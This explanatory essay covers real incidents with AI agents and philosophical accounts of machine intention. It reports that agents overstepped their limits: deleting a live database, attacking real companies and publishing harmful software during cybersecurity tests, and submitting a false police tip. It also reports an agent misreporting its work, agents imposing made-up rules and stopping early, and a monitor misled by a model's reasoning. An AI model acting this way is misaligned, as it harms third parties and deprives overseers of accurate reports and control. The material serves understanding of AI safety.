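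When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent replied that the deletion was "a catastrophic failure on my part". In a reply quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back to an earlier state, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, identified a more useful cause than panic. The agent had been working on software under development, but it could reach the live database, which Masad said "should never be possible". The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in the system enforced it. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. A separate database protects the customer's data whether the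 agent misreads an instruction, ignores it or fails in some other way, just as AECL's hardware interlock on the Therac-25 protected patients regardless of why the software failed.

These repairs covered only Replit's product. Among the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a Cursor agent deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop lost a folder with around 15 years of family photographs. Google's Antigravity agent erased a whole section of a drive while clearing temporary files from one project.

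A coding agent is a better candidate for having goals than Bing was. It divides a task into steps, runs a command, reads the result and tries something else if the command fails, so it selects actions for their effects. Wang and colleagues emphasise another difference, in how much a system does before a person can intervene. Roose could close the window, but Lemkin learned of the deletion after it had happened. Wang and colleagues point out that this depends on how a company sets up the product, so the same model could be fairly harmless in one product and destructive in another.

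The agent may have run the command as a badly chosen step towards a working program, so none of this shows that the deletion was itself a goal. The freeze was in the agent's instructions, but we cannot tell from that how the model processed the instruction when it chose the command.

### What "panicked" could mean

In the blog post *Do not yell at the language model*, software engineer Goedecke suggests that Lemkin's own messages shaped the confession. Lemkin had repeatedly accused the agent of lying and asked it to write an apology. A grovelling admission is a likely continuation of a dialogue full of accusations, and each admission makes another more likely. Goedecke was partly guessing at how the conversations went, but his explanation fits how these models work. It would also explain the confession's dramatic wording.

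The agent's false claim about the rollback is a simpler reason to doubt its account of an inner state. Lemkin could check whether his database could be restored, and the agent was wrong about that, so there is little reason to trust it on something he had no way to check. Lemkin himself told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

Research on other models supports this caution. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which upsetting prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxing prompts partly lowered them. The models could have answered by using what they had learned about anxious people, so the scores alone don't establish that their moods changed. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites evidence that models' reports about themselves can change with the wording around a task even when the task stays the same.

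Models also give conflicting answers about whether they have experiences. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness, and the models consistently denied being sentient. The researchers also examined the models' internal activity and found no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. But *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that leading models regularly described experiences when prompts repeatedly directed them to attend to their own processing. The two studies tested different models, which may explain some of the disagreement, but anyone who accepts the claims of experience as testimony still has to explain why they discount the denials.

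A model's statements about itself can sometimes be informative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an introspective statement to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. Its experiments inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and checked whether the model reported it. According to the summary in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), Anthropic's Opus models succeeded about 20% of the time in favourable conditions, with almost no false alarms. Some reports therefore depend on what is happening inside the model, but recognising an inserted concept is very different from feeling panic.

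Nobody has published a test of this kind on Replit's agent. Finding an internal pattern associated with panic would not show that the agent felt panic. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that such a pattern can influence behaviour without being a feeling, and that a model can represent fear while attributing it to the user or to a fictional character. An internal state that made hasty commands more likely would matter to Replit's engineers whether or not it felt like anything. To find it, they would have to change the agent's situation and run the agent again, as xAI did with Grok's instructions. In 2026, researchers also used experiments to investigate what a model had believed when it caused harm.

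## AI agents that acted on other people's systems, 2026

In 2026, AI agents posted thousands of messages on a stranger's website, gave police a false tip about a murder and broke into computers belonging to outside organisations. Most of these agents were being tested or used internally by their developers, not working for customers, so they had not been deployed in the usual sense.

These test agents are still comparable to deployed systems, because they acted on real people and organisations. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was also a test vehicle, driving on a public road. The distinction between testing and deployment matters more for estimating risk, because developers often give agents unusually difficult or aggressive tasks in tests and turn off safeguards that customers would have. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a product would do the same thing.

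In July 2026, OpenAI models under test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The article reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs weeks earlier.

### A German wiki and a false murder tip

An earlier incident was less serious but involved far more agents. In May, The Brussels Times reported, thousands of OpenAI agents visited a German wiki that software developers write and edit together. The agents were allowed only to read the site, but they got around the restrictions and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to collect tips about the program they were running in. The European Commission is looking into the incident.

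If there were at least 2,000 agents, they posted an average of at most nine messages each. One person who posted nine unwanted messages would be a minor nuisance, but a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and many of them may make the same bad choice.

On 18 July, a single agent running Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was a police page about the case. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid it to submit forms. In the tip, the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street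 named on the page. The page had not described a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

A false witness statement could count as destructive, but the model had to work that out because its instructions didn't specify it. A human tester would hardly need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. People who write instructions for agents can't list every harmful action, and they may leave out one that seemed too obvious to mention.

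The tip ended up in spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, because its task was to invent examples and it left the optional name and contact fields blank. But if the tip had reached a detective, investigating it would have wasted just as much time either way.

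Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the case, along with others that the company said had minimal real-world impact. In one test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted several forms because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Mythos 5, a more capable Claude model, twice accessed government data that was available only for a fee.

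Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* quotes the company's explanation that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. This describes the paid data case well, but the unexpected confirmation page looks more like an ordinary mistake about how a website works. Anthropic responded to these cases by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

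### Anthropic's explanation in July

An earlier set of incidents provides much better evidence about why an agent caused harm. After OpenAI disclosed what had happened at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

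All three were doing a cybersecurity exercise called capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a piece of secret information, the flag. Anthropic wanted the models to attack something, but not these organisations.

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained users' data. In one run it deleted a user's account.
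- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems ran the software, and the model then got into a security company's database.
- An internal research model, which Anthropic has not released, lost contact with its assigned target and broke into another organisation's system.

The instructions had told all three models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. In July Anthropic said the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation, "arguably reasonably", since such exercises often include realistic details. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

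Some of the evidence in the July report was already hard to reconcile with this. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that the company was real. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself again that everything was simulated.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and had searched about 481 million records for others. It now thought the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was recklessness, by which it meant a willingness to risk harm in pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

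The faulty set-up was still an essential part of the cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that no model had decided to break out and the exercises had given the models false information. The set-up explains how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they carried on after seeing signs that the systems were real.

A different test also suggests that the set-up was only part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)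 reports that the model posed as other people to pressure a real software developer.

### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

An AI agent's run leaves a written record of its instructions, its actions, their results and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. In July Anthropic had relied mostly on the chain of thought. For the September report, researchers also used the record for experiments. They could cut it off at any point, change a line and let the model continue from there many times.

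#### Showing the evidence out of context

The researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system. They showed each result the model had received during the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems.

During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. In 72% of cases its reasoning treated the result as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about the situation stopped it from doing so.

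Some of this difference may be reasonable. The instructions had said there was no internet access, and someone with good reason to think they are on a film set will interpret a police car differently from someone who sees only the car. But this explanation becomes harder to defend as the evidence builds up, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested where it was.

#### Altering the record

Evidence that its targets were real did not make Mythos 5 less likely to act outside the exercise, although it should have if the model went ahead because it believed the internet was simulated. The researchers reran the episode from just before the model committed to publishing the harmful software, adding signs that the systems were real, signs that they were fake, or nothing. With signs that they were real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to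 88%, but it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns in all three conditions.

This is the strongest evidence against the July account. The model's actions hardly changed, even though what it wrote about its situation changed a great deal.

The belief did have some effect, though. In every rerun where the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to publish the software by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model seems to have needed near certainty, rather than a strong suspicion, that it would cause real harm before it would stop.

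Reminders of the task's limits worked only briefly. The researchers added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took between reading it and reaching the harmful action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

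Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. By this point the record contained hundreds of steps towards publishing the software. The effect resembles the way Bing's strange messages built up in long conversations. If momentum explains most of the behaviour, the phrase "biased reasoning" may imply more of a motive than there was.

#### Asking the model questions

The researchers also stopped the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to the plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the software, around the 1,400th, even though the evidence that the systems were real had been growing throughout.

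The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not see. When it acknowledged possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

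The contradictions show that at least some of the answers were not accurate reports of a stable belief. They don't show that the private answers were honest and the others were lies. Small changes in wording also altered the answers in other experiments, and a question about a private note may simply lead to a more doubtful reply. The answers warrant the same caution as the Replit agent's story about panic.

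#### Reading internal activity

Finally, the researchers looked for beliefs the model had not put into words. One tool turns a pattern of internal activity into a description in ordinary language. Another measures how closely a pattern resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real. The second tool detected patterns associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

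Both results are consistent with unspoken doubt, but the second difference is small and the first tool sometimes produces false statements. Its descriptions can also have an innocent meaning. One, that the model was "building a justification for continuing", may be no more than an accurate summary of a paragraph arguing that the internet was simulated. Anthropic treats these readings as weak support for its other experiments, and they would not be convincing alone.

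### How the other two models differed

The same methods gave different results for the other models, so one explanation does not cover all three.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its reasoning said about the outside systems | They were simulated | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | They were real but part of the exercise |
| How it checked | It ran no systematic test | It ran many tests but drew the wrong conclusion | It almost never asked whether it had permission |
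| What reliably stopped the attack in reruns | A plain statement that the system was real | A statement in its own reasoning that the system was real | A message forbidding access |

The internal research model tried hardest to find out where it was. It wrote at length about this and ran experiments before deciding that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It had some grounds for this, since a few replies arrived implausibly fast. But in its reasoning it described only 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each piece on its own classified 66% that way. When researchers replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

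The model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign that its newest model behaved best. In the September experiments, researchers restarted the run at the moment of recognition and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model backed off only 5.5% of the time, which made the original stop look more like luck.

A low rate over ten actions might still add up. If each further set of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

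1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 0.43

and within 500 actions it would be about 94%. But the decisions may not be independent. A model that has just explained to itself why it should continue is likely to repeat the explanation, and in that case it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, and even under the first assumption the model could do a lot of damage before stopping.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, said yes 89% of the time when researchers asked whether its target was a real company. But it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, usually on the grounds that the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. When researchers then asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

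Adding more proof that the company was real barely changed how often Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the company's system, from 69% of reruns to 67%. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those reruns involved only reading. An explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore had the relevant fact and could draw the right conclusion from it, but did not raise the question until somebody asked.

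These differences affect which precautions would have helped. Clearer signs that a system was real might have stopped the internal research model sooner but would have had no effect on Opus 4.7. Telling the models precisely which systems were in scope would probably have helped with all three, provided they remembered this over a run of many hours.

### Whether newer models behave better

A few long records can't show how often a model would do such things, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, respectively.

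These rates are probably higher than customers would see, because another AI system simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users set an impossible task with unclear limits. The results are also hard to interpret, because in every run with severe harm the model had correctly stated that something about the situation was fake. Attacking a simulated company harms nobody, so a model that correctly recognises a simulation has done nothing obviously wrong, but it is concerning that Mythos 5 had said the same thing about real companies.

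The comparison also makes the newer models look slightly better than they are, because Mythos 5 did unusually badly. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs. Anthropic warns against ranking its models too precisely on these tests, but the results don't look like steady progress.

Newer models did better on other tests. In ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported on a different test, which ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed test environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside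 the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Because Mythos 5.1 scored zero on the first test but 21% on the second, a low score on a single test is not very reassuring.

Newer models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether later models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Improvements from training should carry over to real systems, at least partly, but good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test might disappear.

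#### What training may have contributed

Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now regrets its choice between two versions of the model. The training for one version included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it much more usable and it scored only slightly worse on safety tests.

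Later experiments suggested that the missing tasks would have helped. On a test that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (worst), a version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8, while the released version averaged 4.1. The test used only 12 scenarios. As with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, people who tried out the model briefly missed some of its problems.

Training can also reward the wrong behaviour directly. Axios reported that during one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly exploited parts of their environment when their normal tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. The reward depended on finishing the task, which was a proxy for finishing it acceptably.

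### No sign of a separate goal

Anthropic's September report is more critical of its models than its July report, but both reached the same conclusion about what the models were trying to do. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. Mythos 5, for example, published harmful software because it was looking for the flag.

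The models' behaviour when they could give up supports this. Researchers reran the internal research model with an instruction that it could end a task that had become impossible, without penalty. In every run, it gave up within four turns of losing its target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but another fault in the set-up stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into an outside organisation's system. If either model had been using the exercise as cover for some other aim, it would have had a reason to keep going.

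The finding is limited because the researchers studied only three incidents in depth, used other AI models to classify most of the answers, and sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to have a belief. The private-note experiment also leaves some doubt about how open Mythos 5 was with its operators, although the model didn't try to hide what it had done. Even if Opus 4.7 had no separate goal, the company whose user data it downloaded still had reason to be concerned.

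Anthropic tested whether one of its automatic monitors, itself a language model, would have noticed the incident. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the rest as harmless. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's staff also mistakenly took the model's account at face value in July.

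All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that made the models. Anthropic has asked METR, an outside evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents independently. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. METR does not appear to have published any results from this investigation by early December 2026. It published a report on 5 November about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation.

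### Severe harm from harmless instructions

The capture-the-flag models had been told to attack something. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in more ordinary work by computer-use agents, which operate a computer's programs and settings for a person. In one example, a user wants an account with limited rights, but the agent changes the login rules for the whole computer instead of for that account, which makes every account less secure.

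Such failures are too rare to find by waiting for them, so the researchers automated the search:

1. They took harmless tasks from OSWorld, an existing collection of everyday computer tasks.
2. A language model suggested a harm that could plausibly occur during each task, and reworded the instruction slightly to make the harm more likely. The new wording still had to be harmless and realistic.
3. An agent attempted the task, and another automatic system judged whether it had done any harm.
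4. If it had not, the language model used the result to revise the wording, and the agent tried again.

The search began with 361 reworded instructions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, up to 72.5% of those involving the computer's operating system eventually led to harm, as did 60.8% of those involving several applications. People confirmed 117 of the successful instructions, and many of these also caused harm with other companies' agents.

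The percentages measure how often a determined search can find some innocent wording that leads to harm, so they don't imply that Haiku 4.5 does serious harm in most everyday tasks. Like Fritz Hager's experiments with the Therac-25, they show that a normal action is enough to trigger harm, but not how often this happens in normal use.

Jones and colleagues use "unintended behaviour" in a narrower sense than usual. They exclude simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", and count only coordinated efforts by the agent towards a harmful outcome. They identify these by reading the agent's written reasoning, which they admit is an imperfect guide, and the experiments on Mythos 5 support that caution. "Deliberate" can also be ambiguous. In their own example, the agent deliberately changed the login rules because it had misread the request, and nothing suggests that it was trying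 to weaken the computer's security.

### A dating service's missing preferences

In November 2026, Jake Kozloski, the head of the dating service Keeper, accused Claude of sabotaging the company's software during ordinary use. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) sets out his account, which he based on work logs, messages and the code's history.

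Keeper was using Claude agents to build software that matched members partly by the looks they preferred. On 20 October, the company's head of machine learning told Claude to keep every preference unless it made the results less accurate, and Claude agreed. An hour later, one of its helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and half an hour after that, another did the same with skin tone. Two days later, a reviewing agent said that a human should decide. The agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". In November, Claude drafted a message telling the head of machine learning that every preference was included.

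According to Keeper, about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences. The code discarded a whole entry if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who had asked for "light skin and blue eyes" also lost the preference for blue eyes.

Kozloski called this the silent imposition of an ideology. The evidence for the deletion seems fairly good, but the evidence for sabotage is weak. He had asked a Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question. The same model summarised the timeline he published, and Keeper chose which records to release. The reported events fit at least as well with a more ordinary explanation, that one agent made up a cautious rule and others treated it as settled. By 20 November an agent working on a different task had also adopted it. The rule was also clumsy, because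 it threw out preferences about freckles, which the software did not track.

Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anyone's work. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, quotes company representative Edwin Arbus on wider complaints about unfinished tasks. He said that during long jobs Claude sometimes follows rules it wrote for itself so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. The company had noticed this in its own work.

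Users had some reason to be suspicious. For two days in June, Anthropic had secretly limited the help its model Fable 5 gave with developing advanced language models. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and Arbus admitted that hiding the limits was a mistake. But people at Anthropic made that decision, so it is not evidence that an agent at Keeper was trying to undermine its user.

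Agents can also be too cautious, so developers now have to watch for agents that give up too soon as well as agents that won't stop. In a test of open-ended research tasks, Mythos 5.2 stopped work without running an experiment in 63% of sessions of medium difficulty. Changes to its instructions could reduce the number of early stops. Anthropic had left the impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training partly because it feared they would make the model lazy, though it no longer thinks they contributed much to that problem. Nobody has shown that training models to respect boundaries caused the early stopping in Mythos 5.2.

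## Whether any of these failures needed intention or sentience

Jake Kozloski implied that Claude had an aim of its own when he accused it of sabotaging Keeper's software. Nobody would say that the one-byte counter in the Therac-25 had an aim. The pricing programs, ranked feeds, test car and AI agents fall in between, and whether any of them had intentions depends partly on what counts as an intention.

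Investigators attributed these failures to causes such as wrong sensor readings, badly chosen measures, missing checks and agents that persisted with a task, none of which requires a machine that can feel. Adding fear to the account of Mythos 5, or greed to the account of Knight's router, would not help anyone predict or prevent the next accident. The explanations work equally well whether or not these systems could feel, so they do not prove that none of them could.

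### The view that only people have intentions

Samuel argued in 1960 that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2019) develop a similar view in *AI, Agency and Responsibility*, using the Volkswagen emissions fraud as their main example. Volkswagen put software in about 11 million diesel cars that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

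Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests had only causal agency, meaning that it helped to make something happen. In their view, the intentional agency belonged to people at Volkswagen, who wanted the cars to pass. They call the combination of a user, a designer and a device "triadic agency", and they think it also describes AI systems.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it will learn, so its makers and owners are responsible for what it does.

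This view directs attention to the people who can change things, and in the Volkswagen and Robodebt cases those people made the decisions that mattered. It also makes it harder for a company to shift blame onto its software.

But where a goal came from does not determine whose goal it is. Evolution gave people hunger, yet a hungry person's wish to eat is their own. Bryson could answer that evolution has no purposes to pass on, while an engineer does. But an engineer's purposes may explain very little of what a learned system does. Anthropic wanted Mythos 5 to find a flag on an assigned system. That explains why the model was looking for one, but not why it published harmful software in a public registry, which nobody at Anthropic wanted.

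Johnson and Verdicchio can attribute that step to the model's causal agency, but a falling brick also has causal agency. An engineer choosing safeguards needs to distinguish a brick from a program that looks for another route when the first one fails, though a judge deciding which company should pay may not need to.

### The view that goals are patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett thought that whether a system has goals depends on how best to predict it. *True Believers* (1981) describes several ways to make such predictions. We can calculate what a thing will do from physics, or assume that it will work as its designer planned, as most people do with an alarm clock. We can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as rational, working out what it should believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. People do this when they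 play chess against a computer, because they can't calculate what its circuits will do.

An obvious objection is that this makes it too easy to have goals. Dennett describes a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description fits the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but we have no reason to adopt it, because it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict.

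Knight's router is more like the lectern than the chess computer. If it had wanted to fill customers' orders, it would have stopped once it had filled them. We can predict its behavior much better by assuming that it sent another small order whenever the Power Peg feature was on.

For Mythos 5, by contrast, "It wants the flag" correctly predicts that the model will try another method when one fails. The stance can also help to choose between possible goals. For example, the internal research model was ready to give up an impossible task, which counts against the idea that it wanted to escape from its test.

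Some critics say that the goal then exists only in the observer's interpretation, because someone who could follow every calculation would not need to mention it. Dennett replies with imaginary Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and lips as he orders 500 shares. If they do not also see that he could have placed the order in many other ways, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact to find beyond such patterns, so his reply, though good, will not satisfy anyone who thinks that an intention must also involve the right kind of inner state.

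Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also avoid questions about inner states. They count a system as an agent if it meets these conditions:

- It is interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings affect each other.
- It is autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside prompt.
- It is adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes its state.

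Whether a program counts as adaptable depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer considers. A rival shop that sees only prices would call a Q-learning pricing program adaptable, because it learns to respond differently to a price cut. Someone who can see the formula that updates the program's table would see it follow the same rule throughout. Floridi and Sanders accept this and ask people to state which level they are using.

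They also separate accountability from responsibility. In their terms, an artificial agent can be accountable for harm when it is the source, and people can repair or delete it for that reason, but it is not responsible in the sense of deserving blame. The distinction is useful, although a company trying to avoid blame would probably welcome the claim that its software was accountable.

### The view that intention requires consciousness

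In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argues that neither the right behaviour nor running a program is enough for understanding. He imagines himself in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that would convince a native speaker. He still does not understand any Chinese, even though he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program.

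Many critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man inside does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not understand a word of Chinese. Critics think this assumes what Searle needs to prove, because someone who had memorised so many rules might contain a process that understood Chinese without being able to report it.

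In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argues that a mental state must be conscious or able to become conscious. On this view, a sleeping person can still intend to visit Paris, but a thermostat only behaves as if it wanted the room to be warm.

If Searle is right, only a system capable of consciousness can have real intentions. There is no good evidence that any of the systems in these cases had that capacity. In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), he goes further and dismisses the fear that superintelligent computers might set out to destroy humanity, because he thinks they would have no beliefs, desires or motivations.

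A program does not need to be conscious to cause harm. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks readers to imagine analysing a program and predicting that it will destroy humanity. Learning whether the program will be conscious would give them no reason to change that prediction. Similarly, fifteen outside systems ran Mythos 5's harmful software, whether or not Mythos 5 felt anything.

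Searle may be right about what we mean when we say that a person intends something. His account is much less useful to accident investigators, because they can't tell from a log whether the system experienced anything.

### A test for agency

Some researchers have proposed tests for agency that do not require settling the dispute about consciousness. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes with what it does.

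One of their examples is a mouse looking for cheese on an icy floor. In a simple version, the cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. The mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose 10% of the time. If it goes right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the floor becomes so icy that the mouse slips 90% of the time, going right would succeed only 18% of the time and going left 82%, so a mouse that adapts to the ice will switch to going left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right might often reach the cheese on the original floor, but it would not be going right in order to reach it.

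Researchers can represent this with a causal diagram. Some variables stand for events, such as where the mouse goes and whether it eats. Others stand for the mechanisms behind those events, such as how slippery the floor is. Researchers then change a mechanism and see whether the mouse's policy changes in response.

Whether a system passes the test for agency depends on what counts as part of it. If an electrician wires a thermostat to a cooler by mistake, the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on as the room gets colder. The thermostat alone fails the test, but the thermostat and the electrician together may pass, because the electrician will notice the cold and change the wiring. Similarly, a trained model can fail while its settings are fixed but pass if developers keep retraining it.

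This is useful after an accident, because investigators have to say which part of the arrangement was adapting.

### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome already guaranteed.

In the burglar example, suppose that a lit room is worth 10 points to someone and that getting up to press the switch subtracts 1. Pressing the switch is then worth 9 points, and staying put is worth 0. If somebody else guarantees that the room will be lit, staying put becomes worth 10, so the person has no reason to get up. This means that lighting the room was the intention. If somebody instead guarantees that the burglar will be alerted, staying put is still worth 0 and the person still presses the switch, so alerting the burglar was only a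 side effect.

In symbols, where *a* is the action the agent chose, *b* is an alternative and *o* is an outcome of *a*, the agent intended *o* if

value of *b* with *o* guaranteed ≥ value of *a*

The full definition adds further conditions and covers means as well as final aims. A thief who breaks a window to steal a painting intends to get into the house, because the thief would leave the window alone if the door were open.

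Researchers can't read the values directly from a language model, but they can describe a situation in which the outcome is already certain and see whether the model chooses differently. Ward and colleagues use this kind of test to infer models' intentions from their behavior.

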